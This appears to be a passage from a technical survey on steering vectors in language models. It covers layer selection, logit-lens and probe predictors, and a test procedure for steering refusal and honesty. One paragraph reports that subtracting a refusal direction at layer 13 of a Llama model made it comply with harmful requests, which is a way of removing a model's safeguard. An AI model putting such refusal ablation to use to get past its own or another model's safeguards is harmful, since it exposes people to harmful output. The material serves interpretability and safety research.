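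A third layer is often unnecessary. For a third of the Llama questions and 61% of the Aya questions, the best set of three included a bottom layer that had almost no effect. Nelwan and Wicaksono therefore added a gate that stops adding layers when the predicted gain levels off. The gate kept nearly all the benefit with fewer layers, and in one combination of model, trait and strength it also prevented many breakdowns in fluency.

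Nguyen and colleagues ran the same ranker on five models. It raised the average probability of the matching answer to 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for TopoSteer, but took nearly twice as long and made the text slightly less fluent. Gadgil and colleagues had already tried steering at the two or three layers their predictor ranked highest. Two layers worked best for difference-of-means vectors on multiple-choice questions, but one layer was better when the method also computed a new vector for each input.

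### Predicting whether a concept can be steered

Before choosing a layer, a developer may want to know whether steering can work at all. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens to predict this, measuring how often the lens ranks the correct next word first at each layer. Across 24 pairs of contrasting answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", the highest lens accuracy at any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation is trivial, since many concepts scored zero on both measures. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was 0.84 or higher in three models but about 0.5 in the other two.

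The lens also helped choose the layer. In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer with the highest lens accuracy gave at least 99.6% of the best possible effect on all five types of factual question, as long as Billa excluded the final layer. Including that layer made the method fail on geography. The lens requires one pass per prompt, so it takes about one-thirtieth of the compute of a sweep of a 32-layer model.

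A trained linear probe was much worse for choosing the layer to steer. It separated the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, although steering at early layers had no effect. For sequences such as days of the week, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer.

Steering in the middle of the model, as is common, also failed for facts. A vector from "London" to "Paris" had no effect at layer 13 of Gemma, but at layer 22 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". This agrees with Agarwal's finding that entity steering works best in late layers.

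Billa argues that the middle layers already contain the answer in a nonlinear form, because a small neural network could recover it from them. But on geography questions the small network was 100% accurate, while the model was right only 60% of the time. The small network had probably learned some of the answers during its own training. If so, the middle layers may contain only the question, with the model working out the answer later, as deferral would predict.

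Lens accuracy is less useful for refusal and honesty, which have no single correct next word. Cheng and colleagues also found that a refusal vector can work through later layers without favouring any particular word under the lens. To guide refusal steering in a 16-layer Llama model, Billa used how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. Separation and steering effect rose together across the eight layers tested. Subtracting the direction at layer 13 made the model comply with harmful requests, while subtracting it at layer 0 left its refusals unchanged.

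### A test procedure for refusal and honesty

None of these selectors has predicted the best layer for refusal and honesty across several models, so a developer still needs to test candidate sites. The procedure below narrows the candidates using measurements that take little compute. It requires separate sets of prompts for building the vector, choosing the site and measuring the final result. Some prompts in each set should be reworded versions of others, to reveal choices that depend on the wording.

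A developer can choose where to steer by patching, which means copying states from one prompt into another and checking whether the response changes. For refusal, the developer pairs a harmful request with a harmless one that has the same number of tokens and differs in only a few words. For honesty, the pair is a prompt with a reason to lie and the same prompt with a neutral sentence in place of the reason. The developer patches each layer, first at the tokens that differ and then at the answer position. If patching the differing tokens stops changing the response at layer 18 and patching the answer position starts changing it at layer 20, an ablation should act on those tokens before layer 18 or on the answer position from layer 20. If neither patch changes the response at some layers, the information may be at tokens in between, such as those of the chat template. The developer should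 test easy and hard prompts separately, since their cues may reach the answer position at different layers.

**Single-layer sweeps.** The patching results don't show where to add a vector, so the sweep should cover the whole model. A developer can start by testing every fourth layer at four or five strengths, then test every layer around the best results. Each layer should be tested with its own vector and with one from a layer where the cue has already reached the answer position, since a vector from an earlier layer may be missing information.

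**Comparing one layer with a range at equal total strength.** Suppose the best single layer is 14 and the range is 12 to 16. The developer uses the formula above to scale the five vectors so that their sum is as long as the single vector. If the vectors are equally long and have an average cosine of 0.65, each needs 1/√(5 + 20 × 0.65), or about 0.24, times the single vector's strength. Because vectors can fade in later layers, the developer should also compare how much each method shifts the activations near the output. A second comparison, with the strength tuned separately for each method, shows which works better in practice. The developer can also try a bell-shaped schedule across the range, like the one Góral and colleagues used.

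To compare applying the vector once with applying it repeatedly, the developer tries it at the last prompt token, throughout the prompt, and throughout the output, as in the discussion of Sarvam-30B. The developer tunes the strength separately for each option and scores complete responses.

**Random directions can serve as a control.** Each random vector should have the same length as the real steering vector and act at the same layers, tokens and generation steps. By luck alone, the real vector would have a larger effect than all of 19 random ones 1 time in 20. The developer should run the control on the final setting as well as during the search, because the best setting in a large sweep may have scored well partly by chance.

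The developer should measure the side effects of steering on new prompts. For refusal, this means measuring how often the model gives harmful answers and how often it refuses harmless requests, including ones that sound dangerous. With 500 harmless prompts, a measured rate of 4% has a 95% interval of roughly 2.6% to 6.1%. With 50 prompts, the interval would be too wide to rule out a rate above 10%. For honesty, the developer should count lies, evasions and honest answers separately, and check whether the model's beliefs are still accurate when it has no reason to lie. General ability and fluency need their own tests. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to another model, can detect garbled output but not a fluent answer to the wrong question, so someone also has to read a sample of the responses.

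The developer should set the rule for choosing a site before looking at the final test. One possible rule is to choose the setting that produces the fewest harmful answers while increasing refusals of harmless requests by at most 2% over the unsteered model. If several settings perform about equally well, the one that steers the fewest layers is easiest to recheck after a model update.
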